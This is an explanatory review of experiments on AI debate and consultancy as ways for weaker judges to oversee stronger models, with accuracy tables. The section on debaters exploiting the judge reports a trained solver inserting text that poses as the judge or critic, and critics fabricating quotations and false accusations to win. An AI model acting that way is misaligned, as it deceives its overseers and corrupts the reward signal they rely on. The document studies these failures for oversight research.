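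Real models don't play perfectly, so experiments have to show whether debate works in practice. Most compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and takes questions from the judge. Researchers usually assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* treats consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF. But an ordinary adviser gives the answer it considers best and is usually right more than half the time, so it is harder for debate to beat than a consultant with an assigned answer.

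Early experiments on debate gave mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave debaters a story that the judge couldn't read, and debate did better than consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped judges who couldn't see the text, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. Also in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges on tasks where the debaters had no hidden information, and found that debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

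Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the benefit in the hidden-story experiments came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. Debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story, which probably helped in the same way as the quotations Jain and colleagues gave their fact-checkers. A lone adviser can also obscure evidence. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, this caused many of the judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies.

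### People judging debates between AI models

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions. The 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite sources. Participants gave an answer, had three rounds of discussion in which they could ask questions, and answered again. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

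| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultant, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultant arguing for the right answer | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 60.9% | 37.4% |

The last two rows combine results that the paper gives separately for people who initially agreed or disagreed with the consultant. They show that people tended to follow the consultant either way. If those rates held, a consultant who was right more than about 70 per cent of the time would lead people to the right answer more often than debate did. But people would still accept 63 per cent of the consultant's wrong answers.

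Debate seemed to help people who started with the right answer keep it. Those with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debate sessions and 22.9 per cent of consultancy sessions. Sceptics' final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.2).

People were overconfident with both methods. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. Always saying 50 per cent would score 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after a debate and worse after a consultancy.

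Assigning sides at random also makes the test less realistic. When a consultant had to defend a false claim, GPT-4o might well have called that claim false if asked directly. When a model is mistaken, the debater on the correct side has to argue for a claim the model would normally call false, and may do it badly. These experiments don't measure how well debate exposes the errors a model makes on its own.

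Carro and colleagues tested people on less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides. About half of the participants held a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, saw one debate or consultancy about them, and chose again. Two of the groups that saw debates then discussed them, either with other people or with two AI models. The figures below predate those discussions.

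| Group | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The researchers analysed 507 human judgments in all and emphasise the second row, where accuracy rose significantly (p = 0.028). That group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, it had only 92 people, so its final accuracy of 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's 48.8 per cent. But accuracy also rose in the other two groups that saw debates, although neither rise was significant on its own. Together, the three groups are better evidence of a modest benefit than any one of them.

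Discussing the debates with other people did not improve accuracy further. Combining people's separate answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent (p = 0.028). Confidence was also informative for individuals. Answers that people rated at 85 or more out of 100 for confidence after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but made up only 28 per cent of all answers.

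### When AI judges benefit

Results for AI judges in the same study varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent (p = 0.044), but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent (p = 0.068), and Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent (p < 0.01). All three models answered most questions correctly without debate. A debate gives the wrong answer as much space as the right one, so it may lead a judge that would have answered correctly to choose the wrong answer.

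Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate reliably helps, using programming problems and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model argued for or against it, depending on whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Unlike in most earlier experiments, no model had to defend an answer it rejected. In their version of consultancy, the proposer argued for its own solution without a critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added competition maths.

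They scored judges separately on right and wrong solutions. For each kind, precision is how often the judge's label is correct, and recall is the share of such solutions that the judge labels correctly:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The final score, macro-F1, is the average of the two F1 values. On one set of puzzles, a judge that accepted every solution would have been right 60.8 per cent of the time but scored a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

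| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Proposer's arguments added | Critic's opening added | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
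| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On maths, all three judges did worse when the proposer argued for its solution than when they saw only the solution. In transcripts from the less capable models, the extra argument led judges to accept more wrong solutions. This is direct evidence that a one-sided explanation can hide errors a judge might otherwise catch.

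A critic's opening statement raised scores noticeably in four of the eight rows, compared with showing the solution alone. The rest of the debate added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings on puzzles and code, adding the critic to consultancy made the judge accept wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic therefore helped the judge detect errors and didn't just make it more likely to reject any solution.

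A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because judges accept fewer solutions after a debate. The researchers recalculated the results as balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on right solutions with its accuracy on wrong ones. Debate still beat consultancy by 13 to 14 points in those three pairings.

Elasky and colleagues suggest, based on the puzzles and code, that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In a sample of correct verdicts on code, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. The researchers treat the two conditions as a hypothesis because that part of the study had only five pairings.

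Even the successful judges may not have done much independent checking. Their scores were within three points of the critic's. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because critics are wrong more often on harder questions, but the researchers suspect that judges were largely accepting the critic's view without checking it. If so, a developer could use the critic's verdict directly and get about the same result. But developers use a weaker judge because they may not be able to trust the stronger model.

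### Debaters that learn to exploit the judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but training also teaches debaters how to mislead the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first significant improvement in judges' accuracy from training debaters, after an earlier attempt failed. The debates were about a text that the judge couldn't see.

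Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without access to the right answers. In the baseline, the trained model worked alone and earned r, the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted its solution. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short objection and earned 1 − r.

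Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. It inserted text posing as the judge or the critic, and by 30 per cent of the way through training it did this in about 90 per cent of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start, and the solver kept the accuracy it had gained. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the right answers.

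The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

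They also describe similar training by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Debate can therefore improve a model's answers even when the critiques are unreliable. That may be good enough for a developer who plans to discard the critic after training, but not for someone who relies on it to find errors. Late in Kenton and colleagues' training, the critic rarely conceded that a solution was right. As with the loan critic that objects to all 100 decisions, the fact that it objected gave little information, and only the content of the objection could help.

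In another test, the researchers used the right answers to train the critic. It learned well when they rewarded it for labelling solutions right or wrong. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. A critic that can identify wrong answers can therefore still fail to convince a judge that they are wrong.

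Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. According to Kenton and colleagues, Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic made answers more accurate, but optimising the critic added little. In Kenton and colleagues' own early trials, an untrained critic did no better than no critic. Gould and colleagues selected the best of several outputs instead of training the model, which may explain the difference.

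### What a debate shows about the model

A debate can help a judge decide which answer is right without showing which answer the debaters' model would have given. In one of Carro and colleagues' debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued in one role that American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and in the other that the policy had concerned only exploratory research. Someone predicting how Opus would answer a question about a supersonic crash in 2000 can't tell from these assigned roles which position it would take.

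Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that a debater's arguments depend mostly on what earns a reward. They told some critics to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm right solutions, and others to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, both kinds of critic behaved the same way, attacking solutions and quibbling over wording. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even an honest debater with other aims can follow the rules and still disclose information through the transcript that it shouldn't.

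It is also hard to know what to conclude when a critic raises no objection. Saunders and colleagues used a model to choose the better of two answers, either by its rating of how likely each was to contain a flaw or by how serious its written criticisms were. The ratings worked better for summaries, which suggests that the model could detect flaws it didn't put into words, though the written criticisms worked better on two simpler tasks.

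None of these experiments asked people to predict a debater's answer to another question. In the closest test, Carro and colleagues had people read a debate about one subject and then answer a question about a related one. People were right 58.4 per cent of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that they had learned about the subject of the debate, such as supersonic aircraft, rather than about Opus.

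Researchers could instead test whether people or simulators predict a model's behavior better from a debate transcript or from the model's own explanation. Debates in which models choose their own side, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, would probably help more than debates with assigned sides, because they show which answer the model actually gave. If a second copy of the model rejects that answer, the model might also answer differently when asked again.

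Debaters could also argue about the model itself. They might disagree about whether the loan model refused an applicant because of a single month's low income. Each would have a reason to propose a changed application for which the other's explanation would predict the wrong decision, and the judge could run the loan model on that application to see whose prediction was right.
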